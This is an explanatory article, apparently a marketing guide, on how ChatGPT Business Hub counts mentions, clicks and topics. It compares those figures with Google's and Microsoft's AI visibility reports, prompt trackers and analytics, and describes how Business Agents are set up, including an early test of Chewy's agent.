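OpenAI's launch post, as Schwartz quotes it, describes the "number of mentions and website clicks a business receives". A brand name alone doesn't count as a mention, according to Semrush's *ChatGPT Business Hub now shows mentions and clicks*, though most owners would assume it does. Semrush sells its own AI visibility tracking tools, so it has some interest in pointing out the limits of OpenAI's free figures.

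It is not clear what else an answer has to contain. Before the launch, Rijo asked in *ChatGPT builds mention and click charts for verified businesses* (2026) whether OpenAI would count names in the text, product cards, citations or links in the sidebar. According to Semrush's report, a name alone does not count, but any of the others might. OpenAI might also require a link to the business's profile.

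The exclusion may exist because many company names are ordinary words, though this is a guess about OpenAI's reasons. A program that searched for "Target" would also find answers about target heart rates. OpenAI could avoid this by counting a name only when ChatGPT has matched it to a particular business, for example by showing a card for it.

Under this rule, the count can be lower than the number of answers in which users saw the shop's name, and it could change for reasons unrelated to the shop. Suppose ChatGPT names Cedar Trail in 1,000 answers a month and shows a card in 700 of them. If only the cards count, the owner sees 700 mentions. If OpenAI then redesigns ChatGPT to show a card every time, her count rises to 1,000, although ChatGPT names her shop no more often than before.

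Google and Microsoft have their own AI visibility reports, with different counting rules. In *Google, OpenAI, And Microsoft Now Report AI Visibility*, the search columnist Duane Forrester (2026) expects that the three companies' figures will never agree.

### Answers or conversations

Our hiker might ask ChatGPT four questions about jackets in one chat and see Cedar Trail in every answer. That is four mentions if OpenAI counts answers, or one if it counts conversations. If she clicks through to the shop once, the owner's click rate is 25% of mentions by answer, or 100% by conversation.

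A preview that Juozas Kaziukėnas found before launch suggested that the first rule applied. According to Rijo's account of his description, the tool counted "impressions", the number of times a business appeared in ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI has since renamed the figure "mentions" and may also have changed the rule.

In December 2025 Vincent Terrasi, co-founder of the software company Draft & Goal, wrote about a confidential report that OpenAI shared with a small group of publishers. One large publisher's top page had appeared in 185,000 distinct conversations in a month and received 3,800 clicks, or about 2%, according to Rijo. eMarketer's *Gemini 3 challenges OpenAI as ChatGPT traffic to publishers drops* cites data leaked to Terrasi that shows 610,775 impressions and 4,238 clicks for one top-ranked page, or 0.69%.

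The second page had slightly more clicks but a ratio only a third as high. If its impressions include repeat appearances in the same conversation, the counting rule could explain much of the difference. Neither percentage is a benchmark for Business Hub, because both are based on appearances of a publisher's page, while Business Hub counts appearances of a business.

### Clicks and profile views

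Website clicks are the easiest figure to interpret, but they leave out some of the customers ChatGPT sends. The hiker might read about Cedar Trail in ChatGPT, then type the shop's address into her browser or look it up on Google the next day. Business Hub wouldn't count a click in either case. She might also buy the same jacket from another retailer, in which case ChatGPT has helped the brand but not Cedar Trail.

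A Business Agent sends shoppers to the shop's website to pay, and it is unclear whether those clicks count in the brand tab, the agent tab or both. It is also unclear whether the figures include clicks on ads. Before the launch, Schwartz thought the tool was separate from OpenAI's advertising business and covered only unpaid answers, but he was judging from the preview.

Some users open the shop's profile before they go to its website, while others click straight through from an answer. The three totals therefore may not shrink in order like the stages of a sales funnel, and a shop could have more website clicks than profile views.

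It is also unclear whether Business Hub counts each viewer once or counts every time the profile is opened. If it counts every opening, an owner who checks her own profile every morning could add 28 views to the 28-day total, which could be most of a small shop's views.

### Why topics don't explain mentions

Because discovery topics come only from conversations that cite the business's website, they can miss the conversations that produce its mentions.

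Suppose Cedar Trail has published a guide to waterproof ratings. ChatGPT cites it when people ask what "10,000 mm" means on a jacket label, so "waterproof ratings" becomes the shop's top topic. Most of those people may never see the shop recommended. ChatGPT also uses prices from the product feed to recommend the shop's jackets to people planning hiking trips, but cites a magazine's review. Those conversations don't count toward the shop's topics, although they may produce most of its mentions and sales.

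The topics list shows which subjects ChatGPT uses an owner's website for. She can use it to improve those pages, but not to find out why her mentions rose last week. If she mistook the topics for the reasons customers find her, she would conclude, without good evidence, that she should write more about waterproof ratings.

In a 2025 essay that Rijo quotes, the consultant Glenn Gabe proposed that AI companies report impressions "based on a site's content being referenced or quoted". This would be closer to a citation count and would suit a publisher, whose articles ChatGPT may cite in answers about other companies' products. OpenAI instead reports the number of mentions, which suits a retailer better, and shows only the themes of the citations. The panel lists at most five topics, so a business with a wide range of products won't see most of its themes.

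### Why a figure may be missing

A figure stays hidden until activity passes OpenAI's reporting threshold, and OpenAI has not said how high that is, according to Everything-PR.

Without a threshold, a topic could reveal private information about a customer, as in this invented example. ChatGPT cites a small outdoor shop's website in two conversations in a week, and Business Hub lists the topic "hiking while pregnant". That Friday, a regular customer tells the owner that ChatGPT led her to the shop's guide to hiking boots. The owner now has reason to suspect that the customer is pregnant, which she told ChatGPT but not the owner. If there had been 400 conversations that week, the owner could not have connected the topic with anyone.

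A threshold makes this harder but doesn't always prevent it. Suppose OpenAI showed only totals of 20 or more, again an invented number. The shop's 28-day total is 20 on Monday and 21 on Tuesday, and the day that dropped out of the period had no mentions. The owner can work out that there was one mention on Tuesday, a total too small for OpenAI to show. Statistical agencies often round their figures or add small random errors to prevent this kind of subtraction. It is unclear whether OpenAI does the same.

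A missing figure does not mean zero. If the threshold were 50 mentions, the owner of a shop with 45 in one period and 55 in the next would see a blank followed by 55. The owner might think ChatGPT had just started mentioning the shop, when mentions had risen by only 22%.

The seven-day view is likely to be blank more often than the 28-day view. A shop with 80 mentions in 28 days averages 20 a week. If OpenAI applied a threshold of 50 mentions to both views, the shop would see figures only in the 28-day view.

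### What OpenAI withholds

Even a business well above the thresholds does not receive:

- the prompts that led to its mentions
- users' conversations, including their chats with its own Business Agent
- data about individual users
- its competitors' figures, or a ranking against them
- confirmation that a click led to a visit or a sale

Buying ads does not give a business access to the prompts. *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system writes the queries it uses to match ads to conversations, that advertisers cannot see these queries, and that OpenAI has no plans to change this.

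Without prompts, the figures seem less useful for understanding how businesses are "represented" in ChatGPT than OpenAI's launch post suggests. If ChatGPT tells someone to avoid Cedar Trail because of its slow refunds, that presumably counts as a mention, just as a recommendation would. The owner could see her mentions double after a bad news story and think her new feed was working.

Without competitors' figures, the owner also can't tell whether a change in mentions comes from her shop's performance or from demand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have 10,000 conversations about waterproof jackets in autumn and ChatGPT mentions Cedar Trail in 690 of them, once each. In spring there are 5,000 such conversations, and it mentions the shop in 500, again once each. Business Hub would show a 28% fall in mentions. But the shop's share of conversations has risen from 6.9% to 10%, so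 ChatGPT has become more likely to mention it. If the owner could see that her competitors' mentions had halved, she would know that fewer people were asking about jackets.

### 690 mentions and 24 clicks

Rijo's report on the launch includes an image captioned "690 mentions, 24 clicks in 28 days, and none of the prompts behind them". The caption doesn't name a business, so the numbers could come from a real account or from a sample screen OpenAI made for the launch. It is safest to treat them as an illustration.

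Dividing the 24 clicks by the 690 appearances of the business gives 3.5%, but this may not be a click-through rate, which is the number of clicks on a link divided by the number of times people were shown the link. Some of the answers in which the business appeared may not have linked to its website, and some of the clicks may have come from answers that cited the website without mentioning the business in the way OpenAI's rule requires.

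The true click-through rate could therefore be higher or lower than 3.5%. If only 200 of the 690 mentions included a link to the website and all 24 clicks came from those, the rate would be 12%. If ChatGPT also showed the link in 1,000 answers that didn't count as mentions, the 24 clicks would have come from a total of 1,200 answers with links, and the rate would be 2%. Business Hub doesn't report how many times ChatGPT showed a link, so an owner can't calculate the true rate.

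A business can still use the ratio for a rough comparison with its own past, provided that OpenAI keeps the same counting rules. But 24 clicks is a small number, so the ratio can change noticeably by chance. Many people saw the business in ChatGPT, and each had a small probability of clicking. If the same month were repeated with nothing changed, the total might be 19 or 30.

Statisticians usually describe counts like this with the Poisson distribution, which applies when events happen independently at a steady average rate. Its standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, is the square root of the average, or about 4.9 for an average of 24 clicks. Two standard deviations either side of 24 gives a rough range of 14 to 34.

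A more exact method is to find the range of averages that could plausibly have produced 24 clicks. If the average were 15.4 clicks per period, 24 or more would occur 2.5% of the time, and if it were 35.7, 24 or fewer would be equally rare. The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 15 to 36 clicks, or 2.2% to 5.2% of the 690 mentions.

Suppose the business improves its profile and gets 34 clicks in the next 28 days, up 42% from 24. Even with no real change, two periods with 58 clicks between them would differ by at least ten about a quarter of the time. The business would need about 41 clicks in the second period before a gap that large had less than a one-in-twenty chance of arising by luck.

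The seven-day view is worse for this purpose. A quarter of 24 clicks is six, which is compatible with an underlying average of anywhere from about two to 13 a week. If an owner checks it every Monday, most of the change they see from week to week will be due to chance.

Mentions are steadier because there are more of them. By the same method, 690 mentions are compatible with an average of about 640 to 743, a margin of less than 8% either way. But the method assumes that events are independent, and several mentions in one conversation are not, so the real margin is wider if OpenAI counts every answer. The same applies to clicks if one shopper clicks several times. The calculation also doesn't allow for real changes in demand, such as more people looking for jackets in a wet month.

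### Figures from real accounts

Some businesses shared their dashboards on 10 November, the day the beta opened. Everything-PR reports that these showed "much lower click rates than OpenAI's own example". This is a reason not to use OpenAI's example as a target, but it does not establish a typical rate.

It also makes the origin of the 690 and 24 more important, because an owner who doesn't know it can't tell whether 3.5% is good or poor. If the figures are OpenAI's example, the first real accounts had ratios well below 3.5%, but if they come from one of those accounts, OpenAI's example must have had a ratio well above that.

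The launch-day dashboards suggest that OpenAI was collecting figures before businesses claimed their profiles. A business that joined that day could hardly have built up a useful history in a few hours, although some may have had earlier access. If OpenAI does supply past figures, new users may be able to see how often ChatGPT mentioned their business before they changed anything. The longest view covers only 28 days, so it makes sense to save those figures before uploading a feed.

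The businesses that posted dashboards are unlikely to be typical. They joined on the first day and had enough activity to pass OpenAI's thresholds, and they presumably included marketing firms that wanted to discuss the new tool. Small retailers may have no figures to post, and companies with disappointing figures may keep them private.

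## How the figures compare with other measures of AI visibility

Business Hub covers only ChatGPT, and its totals don't show which pages or questions produced them. Cedar Trail's owner can fill some of the gaps with Google's and Microsoft's reports, a paid prompt tracker or her own website's records. Marketers say all of these sources measure "AI visibility", but they count different events, so their totals can disagree even when each is correct.

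### One guide on one day

Suppose that five things happen on a Tuesday to Cedar Trail and its guide to waterproof ratings:

- Our hiker asks ChatGPT what "10,000 mm" on a jacket label means. ChatGPT fetches the guide and cites it, but she doesn't click.
- A man using ChatGPT's phone app asks for a jacket. ChatGPT shows a card for Cedar Trail, and he taps through to the shop's website.
- A woman searches on Google. The AI Overview links to the guide and to a jacket, and she sees both links and clicks on the guide.
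- An office worker asks Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, about waterproof ratings. Copilot cites the guide, and he doesn't click either.
- A tracking company asks ChatGPT one question about jackets ten times. Four of the answers name Cedar Trail.

| Method | What it counts | Whose records | Tuesday's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search Console | Links shown in Google's AI features, and clicks on them | Google's | 1 impression for the site, 1 click |
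| Bing Webmaster Tools | Citations of the site's pages | Microsoft's | 1 citation |
| Business Hub | Appearances of the business in ChatGPT, and clicks to its site | OpenAI's | 1 or 2 mentions, 1 click |
| Prompt tracker | Test answers that name the business | The tracking company's | 4 of 10 answers |
| Web analytics | Visits to the site | The shop's | 2 visits, perhaps neither labelled as AI |
| Server logs | Requests for the site's files | The shop's | Requests from both visitors and from AI companies' programs |

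The woman who came from Google appears in both Search Console and the shop's analytics, so adding up the column would count her twice. The hiker isn't in any of the visit counts, although she read an answer that drew on the shop's guide.

Business Hub's figure is uncertain because OpenAI may or may not count the citation of the guide as a mention. OpenAI may also count automated questions, in which case a small shop that pays for heavy tracking on the ChatGPT website could raise its own mention count. With so few mentions, the reporting threshold would probably hide the figure anyway.

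### Google Search Console

Google announced its AI reports on 3 June 2026 in *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console*, and they were available at first to a limited number of sites. They cover AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, with a separate report for Discover, its feed of suggested articles. Google added click data to the reports on 1 December, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*.

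Google counts an impression when it shows a user a link to the site in one of these features. If an answer links to two of the site's pages, the chart counts one impression, but the table of pages counts one for each page, according to Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)*. The page counts can therefore add up to more than the chart's total.

In AI Mode, each follow-up question is a new query, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Now Reports AI Search Impressions. Here’s How To Read Them* (2026), so a hiker who asks four questions could produce four impressions. In an AI Overview, a link counts only after the user scrolls to it or expands the answer to see it. If Google names Cedar Trail without linking to its site, the report doesn't count the mention.

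Google's figures can also be wrong. *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Data Bug* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a logging fault that lowered reported impressions from 9 to 11 November. Business Hub opened on 10 November, so an owner who compares the two services for launch week will see a fall in Google's reported impressions, even though actual impressions may not have fallen.

Google says that half of the sites with daily impressions in its AI features get a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. That leaves the other half, and outside checks disagree about which result is more typical:

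- *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) describes a check of ten sites, in which the rate from AI features was less than half the rate from web search.
- Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, looked mainly at publishers and found a lower rate in AI features on most of the sites.
- Sanchez (2026), in *Search Console AI Clicks*, found a higher rate on most of his agency's client sites, which belong to small businesses.

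None of these is a random sample, and the type of site may explain much of the difference. A summary can be enough for someone who wants the news, but someone who wants to hire a roofer still has to contact one. Google's counting rules may also favor the AI features. An ordinary search result generally counts as an impression when the results page loads, even if the user never scrolls to it, while a link in an AI Overview counts only once it comes into view.

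The reports can't show how many people would have visited if Google had no AI features. Before Google published click data, one site opted out of the features to find out what they contributed. According to *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026), the site may also have gained clicks on its regular listings. If that gain was real, the net loss from opting out would be less than the estimated 21%, but this is only one site's result.

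### Bing Webmaster Tools

Microsoft added an AI report to Bing Webmaster Tools in February 2026. It counts citations in Copilot, in Bing's AI summaries and in some partners' products, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing Webmaster Tools officially adds AI Performance report*. Practical Ecommerce points out that Microsoft doesn't identify the partners or let site owners separate citations by product.

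Some marketers wonder whether the figures in Bing's report include ChatGPT, because OpenAI is a major partner of Microsoft's. *Seer's AI "Need-To-Knows" for June 2026* (2026), a question-and-answer piece from the marketing agency Seer Interactive, answers a related question about data sharing with "Could be." That answer is too uncertain to justify treating Bing's report as a measure of ChatGPT.

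The report lists "grounding queries", the phrases that the AI used to find the pages it cited. Search Engine Roundtable explained at launch that these are probably not the user's own words. If someone asks Copilot whether a jacket marked 10,000 mm will keep them dry through a wet week in Scotland, Copilot might search for "10,000 mm waterproof rating", and the owner would see only that phrase.

Microsoft's data is still more detailed than Business Hub's discovery topics. Microsoft shows owners which pages it cited for a particular phrase. It also reports citation share, which ROI Revolution, another marketing agency, describes as the site's percentage of all citations for the same grounding query. If Copilot made 200 citations for "10,000 mm waterproof rating" and 30 were to Cedar Trail, Cedar Trail's share would be 15%.

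Bing's AI Performance report had no click data at launch, and a large citation count can come from very few pages. Search Influence's *Inside Bing’s New AI Performance Report* lists 19,717 Copilot citations of the agency's own site, spread over 86 pages. One page received 69% of them, or about 13,600, and 5,804 citations came on a single day.

### Prompt trackers

A prompt tracker sends a fixed list of questions to ChatGPT and other systems and records which businesses appear in the answers. It can show the owner things that Business Hub doesn't, such as the full wording of an answer, whether it was favorable and which competitors it mentioned. But the questions come from the tracking company, and customers may never have asked them.

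The answers also change from one run to the next. The best measurement of this is still the September study by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, in which ChatGPT's answers to the same question had few products in common. But the researchers asked each of their 117 questions only three times, so the study doesn't show how steady an average of ten or 100 runs would be.

Ten runs per question is a common choice. Clear Cited's *State of AI Search* says the company repeats each question at least ten times on each system because a single answer is "noise, not data". Seer Interactive also recommends ten runs to reduce uncertainty.

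Ten runs still leave a lot of random variation. Suppose ChatGPT names Cedar Trail in 30% of its answers to a question. If the runs are independent, Cedar Trail will appear in one to six of the ten about 96% of the time. The tracker could show 10% one week and 60% the next, even if nothing had changed. With 100 runs, the result would usually fall between 21% and 39%.

Detecting a change can take hundreds of answers. If the true rate rose from 30% to 40%, a tracker would need about 350 answers before the rise and 350 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Asking 35 questions ten times each in each period would produce enough answers, but the result would be reliable only for the 35 questions as a group.

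More runs don't help if the questions are badly chosen. If customers ask about jackets for a particular trip and budget, 1,000 responses to "the best waterproof jacket" will measure answers that few of them see. ChatGPT can also use its memory of a customer's earlier chats, which a tracker doesn't have. A tracker that sends its questions through the API may also get quite different sources from those on the ChatGPT website, as the September study found.

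A score for one AI system also doesn't apply to the others. *The State of AI Search, July 2026* (2026), by the marketing agency BusySeed, found that three AI systems agreed with one another only 3.3% of the time. BusySeed uses this figure to argue against selling businesses a single AI visibility score. The figure doesn't measure a tracker's reliability, because it compares different systems rather than repeated runs of one.

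A tracker is more useful alongside Business Hub. If Cedar Trail's mentions double while the tracker's rate stays at about 30% over several hundred answers, more people are probably asking about jackets. If both rise, ChatGPT has probably become more likely to name the shop. Wilson-Beales recommends a similar comparison with Google's impressions, and treats a mismatch as a reason to examine the tracker's questions rather than as proof that the tracker is wrong.

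Much of the advice comes from companies that sell trackers or related services. In Fortune (2025), the president of Semrush argued that companies should treat AI visibility as "a new form of brand capital", a view that suits Semrush's business. Clear Cited similarly benefits if customers believe they can't just ask ChatGPT themselves, although the arithmetic supports that claim. The platforms aren't neutral either. Google benefits if sites stay in its AI features, and OpenAI sells advertising to some of the businesses that read its figures.

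### Analytics and server logs

Web analytics software records visits to the shop's own site and, unlike Business Hub, can track a visitor through to a purchase. It usually identifies where visitors came from using the referrer, data that a browser or app sends to the site.

This data is often incomplete. Seer Interactive says ChatGPT's mobile app passes different referral data, so sites with many mobile visitors may undercount their traffic from ChatGPT. In our Tuesday example, the man using the phone app might be counted as someone who typed in the shop's address, and the woman who clicked in the AI Overview might be counted like any other visitor from Google. Business Hub's click count could therefore be higher than the shop's count of visits from ChatGPT even if every page loaded properly.

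A server log lists every request for the site's files, whether from a person or a program. It can show that OpenAI's software fetched the waterproof guide, a request that analytics software would normally miss, but not whether ChatGPT used the guide in an answer. If ChatGPT worked from a stored copy, the log may show no request that day.

Log figures can also look much more impressive than they are. According to BrightEdge's *Meta AI Crawler Traffic Surged 30-Fold Ahead of the Muse Launch*, a hit is one request, not a visit or a person, and heavier pages produce more hits for the same level of interest. The 30-fold surge started from about 30,000 requests on a typical day. An owner who saw a similar jump in her own log would know that Meta's programs were reading more of her site, but not whether more customers were asking about it.

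### What the figures tell publishers

It is unclear whether a news site can claim a business profile. OpenAI bases eligibility partly on industry. Heather Mansfield claimed a profile for her marketing site for charities, which suggests that a site that publishes articles can qualify, but this may not hold for newspapers.

A newspaper would probably get less from Business Hub than a shop does. If ChatGPT cites the newspaper's jacket review and recommends Cedar Trail, the citation could contribute to the newspaper's discovery topics, but Business Hub wouldn't show which review ChatGPT had used.

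OpenAI has given some publishers page-level figures that it leaves out of Business Hub. The leaked publisher reports listed appearances and clicks for individual pages. Before Business Hub opened, Practical Ecommerce reported that OpenAI shared ChatGPT metrics only with publishers that had licensed their content to it.

Google's reports are more useful to a publisher because they identify the pages. Wilson-Beales found that AI features in Discover accounted for a large share of most publishers' visibility but a much smaller share of their clicks. An AI Overview in Search can contain a Top Stories box of news headlines, and he noticed that Google doesn't say in its help pages whether the Search report counts clicks on those headlines as AI clicks. If it does, a publisher could mistake ordinary interest in its headlines for interest in the sources of an AI answer.

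The best public figures on referrals come from outside estimates, and most cover websites in general instead of news publishers:

- AI chatbots sent 0.52% of visits to the 1,000 most popular websites in September 2026, and unpaid search results sent 28 times as many. locaihost_data (2026), in *Which of the top 1,000 websites get the most visits from AI*, took these figures from estimates by Similarweb, a web-traffic research company. ChatGPT was the largest AI source at 91% of the sites.
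- ChatGPT's referrals rose by 157% overnight on 7 May and were still at about that level in August, according to *Brands are the biggest winners of ChatGPT's traffic surge* (Pachal, 2026). Brands' homepages gained the most.
- About 95% of clicks out of ChatGPT go to a handful of sites, according to Similarweb data in *AI Search Isn't Replacing Google, It's Layering On Top* (Jarboe, 2026).

The May jump followed a change in how ChatGPT handles links. A publisher or shop that had changed its own pages that week could easily have attributed the jump to those changes.

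In *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates*, Crowe (2026) reported in November that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers had fallen by up to 90%. Their Google rankings stayed stable, so a publisher that watched only those rankings would have missed the drop.

Referrals from chatbots are unlikely to replace the readers that news sites have lost. US visits to top news sites fell 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026, according to *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026). Part of that fall would have happened anyway, because November 2024 was the month of a presidential election. But if chatbots account for around 0.52% of news sites' visits, even doubling those referrals would recover very little of the lost traffic.

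### What marketers asked for and what they got

On 9 July 2025 Glenn Gabe published "The Case for ASC", an essay proposing his citation-based count of impressions. He wanted ChatGPT, Perplexity and other AI platforms to build an "AI Search Console" (ASC), a reporting service for site owners. Sixteen months later, just before the launch, Rijo judged that OpenAI's tool covered "a narrow slice" of what Gabe had asked for. OpenAI has since added discovery topics, but Microsoft's and Google's reports are closer to Gabe's proposal because they track a site's pages.

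| What marketers want to know | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often they appear | Mentions of the business | Impressions of links | Citations of pages |
| How many people click | Yes | Yes, since 1 December | Not at launch |
| Which pages the AI used | No | Pages it linked to | Pages it cited |
| What people asked | Up to five topics | Groups of queries, announced | Grounding queries |
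| How they compare with others | No | Impression share, announced | Citation share |

On 1 December, *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) described the query groups and impression share as still to come.

Reactions to Google's reports have been mixed. Carolyn Shelby, a search consultant, joked in Search Engine Journal that the June announcement was a birthday gift of "all impressions and no clicks". When Google added click data, Schwartz wrote that he had chuckled at its claim about click-through rates. Wilson-Beales advised publishers to check their own figures before repeating the claim in a board meeting.

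Regulation may have helped marketers get the click data. ROI Revolution reported that the UK's competition regulator had ordered Google to be more open about search. Google still had no AI click reporting to announce on 2 November, as a compliance date approached, according to *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (Southern, 2026). The new data appeared four weeks later.

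Marketers still can't see people's exact questions in any of the three services. Google says so many AI queries are unique that it can't reveal them individually and still protect users' privacy. Its planned query groups will sort searches into themes, much like OpenAI's discovery topics.

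## How a Business Agent is set up and answers a shopper

Cedar Trail's owner can use Business Hub to see that ChatGPT mentions her shop. To answer shoppers' questions, such as whether a jacket runs small, she can publish a Business Agent, which seems to take little work to set up. The quality of its answers depends on the information it can use, and in the first outside test, an agent from the pet-supplies retailer Chewy could not suggest a dog toy.

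### Which businesses can have an agent

Agents are open only to eligible, verified e-commerce and online-service businesses in the United States. Cedar Trail, which sells jackets online from the US, appears to qualify, but a hairdresser in Ohio who sees all her customers in person does not, even if she has claimed her profile.

Many businesses fall between these two. A garden centre, for example, may sell seeds online but trees only on site. "Online service" could mean a tutoring site, a software subscription or an insurance broker. It is unclear whether a wine merchant, whose products OpenAI excludes from its shopping features, could publish an agent to answer questions about deliveries. The US restriction applies to where the business is, not where its customers are, so a shopper in Canada may or may not be able to open Cedar Trail's agent.

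An eligible business may still have to wait for the agent builder. When Schwartz tried to open it in mid-November, he got a notice that it wasn't available yet but that his business would have it "soon". OpenAI explained in the notice, "We're gradually rolling out this feature to different types of businesses." This suggests that OpenAI is adding businesses by category, so two shops that claimed their profiles on the same day could get the builder weeks apart. The notice doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI has rejected a business, but an owner who sees it can't count on having an agent in time for a Christmas campaign.

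### What goes into the agent builder

Old tutorials for Agent Builder, and the news of its closure, probably don't apply to a shop's Business Agent. Agent Builder was an older OpenAI tool for software developers and large companies. In an update to *Introducing AgentKit* (2025), OpenAI announced that the tool would no longer be available from 30 November 2026, less than three weeks after Business Hub opened. Agent Builder and Business Hub appear to be separate products, because OpenAI directed Agent Builder users to its developer tools and to Workspace Agents, another ChatGPT feature, and not to Business Hub.

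The builder in Business Hub takes much of its material from the company's website. Lily Ray, a search consultant who posted an early screenshot, wrote that it "pulls a lot of recommendations out of your website" and called the setup "pretty low-effort". The recommendations are presumably suggested text and settings, which the owner can accept or change.

This saves typing, but it could also copy the website's mistakes into the agent. Suppose Cedar Trail cut its return period from 60 days to 30 last year and forgot to update an old FAQ page. If the builder picks up the old figure and the owner accepts the suggestion without reading it, the agent will tell shoppers they have 60 days. Ray's post describes the setup, so it isn't evidence of how well a finished agent answers.

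According to OpenAI, the owner gives the agent information and guidelines. The information consists of facts about the shop and its products, such as a jacket's sealed seams or a 30-day return period. The guidelines cover how the agent uses those facts. The owner might tell it to ask where a customer is hiking before it suggests a jacket, or to give people with complaints the shop's email address. OpenAI's conduct rules presumably take priority if the owner's guidelines conflict with them.

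Guidelines can't make up for missing information. If the owner tells the agent to recommend only jackets that are in stock, but the agent has no stock data, it might decline to recommend any or, worse, guess.

The owner can test the agent in the builder before publishing it. Testing is important because she won't be able to read customers' chats afterwards. Users see a message that the business gets only "overall usage trends" to help it improve the agent. If the agent misstates the returns policy to 50 people, the owner may see that it was used a lot without learning about the mistake. She would have to find out from complaints or by asking the agent herself.

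A handful of test questions isn't enough. If the agent answers 30 typical questions correctly, its error rate could still be almost 10%, because an agent with that error rate would get 30 right in a row about one time in 20. After 100 correct answers, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 3%. These limits apply only if the test questions resemble the ones customers will ask, so emails the shop has received are a better source than questions the owner makes up. She should also include a few questions the agent should decline, such as one about the price of a tent Cedar Trail doesn't sell.

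After she publishes the agent, she still has to keep its information current. If she changes the returns policy on her website, she should ask the agent about returns again, because it is unclear whether or how soon the agent picks up website changes by itself.

### What the shopper sees

If Cedar Trail has an agent, our hiker will find a "Start chat" button on the shop's profile. A profile can have the blue check without this button. Most verified profiles probably lack it for now, since OpenAI offers verification in many countries but agents only to some US firms.

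When the hiker presses the button, the separate chat opens. It is unclear whether the agent receives anything from her first conversation. If it doesn't, it won't have her $150 budget or her plan to walk for a week, so it makes sense for her to repeat both.

Because the agent works from Cedar Trail's information, its answer will probably also be narrower than one from ChatGPT, which can compare several shops. If another shop sells the same jacket for $20 less, the agent probably has no data about that offer, and Cedar Trail has no reason to supply any. The hiker has to go back to her first conversation to compare shops.

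Before paying on Cedar Trail's website, the shopper can check the agent's answer against the price shown there, which is what the shop will charge.

### One comparison question

OpenAI explains what agents are for with the example of someone comparing two products, who asks how they differ and which features fit her needs. Schwartz quotes the example in his launch report. A full answer to such a question draws on several kinds of data.

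Suppose the hiker is choosing between two jackets at Cedar Trail, the Ridge (on sale for $139) and the Scree ($169). She asks why the Scree costs $30 more, which is better for a week of rain, whether both come in medium in green, and whether she can return a jacket after wearing it. The table breaks a good answer into parts, using invented product details.

| Part of the answer | Data the agent needs | Where the shop could supply it |
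|---|---|---|
| The Ridge costs $139 and the Scree $169 | Current prices, including sale prices | Product feed or another live catalogue |
| The Scree has a higher waterproof rating and zips under the arms for ventilation | Detailed specifications for both jackets | Product descriptions or web pages |
| Both are in stock in a green medium | Current stock for each colour and size | Product feed or another live catalogue |
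| The Scree is better for a week of rain | The specifications, the hiker's plans and some knowledge of hiking | The hiker supplies her plans, and the shop can add advice in its guidelines |
| Cedar Trail accepts worn jackets only if they are faulty | The returns policy | Policy information |
| A link to the Scree's page | The page's address | Product feed or website |

Prices and stock need to come from a source that stays current. When the sale ends, the Ridge goes back to $165 and the gap shrinks to $4. An agent with the old price would still explain a $30 difference, and the hiker would discover the error when she reached the website.

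The specifications are easier to overlook because none of the eleven fields that OpenAI requires in a product feed is for a waterproof rating. In the earlier example, the Ridge's description was "Hooded waterproof jacket with sealed seams", which meets OpenAI's rules but doesn't help anyone compare it with another waterproof jacket. An agent with only that description could give the price difference but not explain it. Cedar Trail's owner can prevent this by adding each jacket's waterproof rating, weight and ventilation to its description.

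The recommendation is partly a judgement, and the owner can influence it. The underlying language model may well have learned in training that a higher rating suits long days of rain, but the owner might write a guideline to suggest the cheaper jacket whenever it would do, or to mention the Scree first because the shop earns more from it. The hiker can't see which guideline the owner chose, but she can ask what the Ridge lacks for her trip, which is harder to answer with a general sales pitch.

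The returns policy doesn't depend on the product catalogue, so an agent without one could answer this part of the question correctly but fail on prices and stock.

### The Chewy test

Juozas Kaziukėnas, the analyst who had spotted early pieces of Business Hub in August, posted a video of a Business Agent within days of the launch. He had found the pet shop Chewy's profile in ChatGPT, which had a blue check and a "Start chat" button. When he asked the agent for dog toys, it refused and replied, "I don't have a live Chewy product catalog connected."

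The simplest explanation is that the agent's answer was accurate and Chewy had published the agent before connecting any products. If so, OpenAI evidently lets a company publish an agent without a live catalogue. That could make sense, since a tutoring site or another online service may have no catalogue to connect.

ChatGPT may also have already had Chewy's product data, with the agent unable to use it. This would matter more to other retailers, because sending ChatGPT a product feed wouldn't be enough to give an agent access to the products. Or the agent may have been wrong about its own setup, since language models sometimes give false explanations of why they can't do something.

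Cedar Trail's owner can check her agent for this problem before she publishes it. After connecting her products, she can ask the agent for the price of one jacket, change that price, and ask again after the next update. If the agent gives the new price, it has access to current data, but if it gives the old one, it may be working from a copy of her website.

The test is very limited evidence about Business Agents in general, because Kaziukėnas reported one request to one company's agent in the first days of a beta. If a missing connection caused the failure, the agent would have failed on nearly every product question, but Chewy could have fixed the connection soon afterwards. The test also does not show how well the agent handled questions about delivery or returns.

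The refusal was better than an invented list of toys and prices, but it was still a poor result for a shopper. ChatGPT itself can recommend products using web pages and merchants' data, so a shopper who stayed there instead of pressing "Start chat" could probably have got a suggestion for a dog toy.

Schwartz then tried the same query and could not reproduce what Kaziukėnas had found. OpenAI may have been releasing the chats to users gradually, as it was with the builder for businesses. Chance is another possible reason. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found in September that ChatGPT's answers to the same shopping question vary a lot, so Chewy might not have come up in the same way. The failed attempt casts little doubt on the original result, which Kaziukėnas had recorded on video, but it meant Schwartz could not check whether the agent refused every time.

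A more informative test would ask agents from 20 or 30 shops the same questions, several times each, and compare the answers with the shops' websites. Scoring prices, stock, specifications and policies separately would show whether the agents lacked data or misused the data they had.

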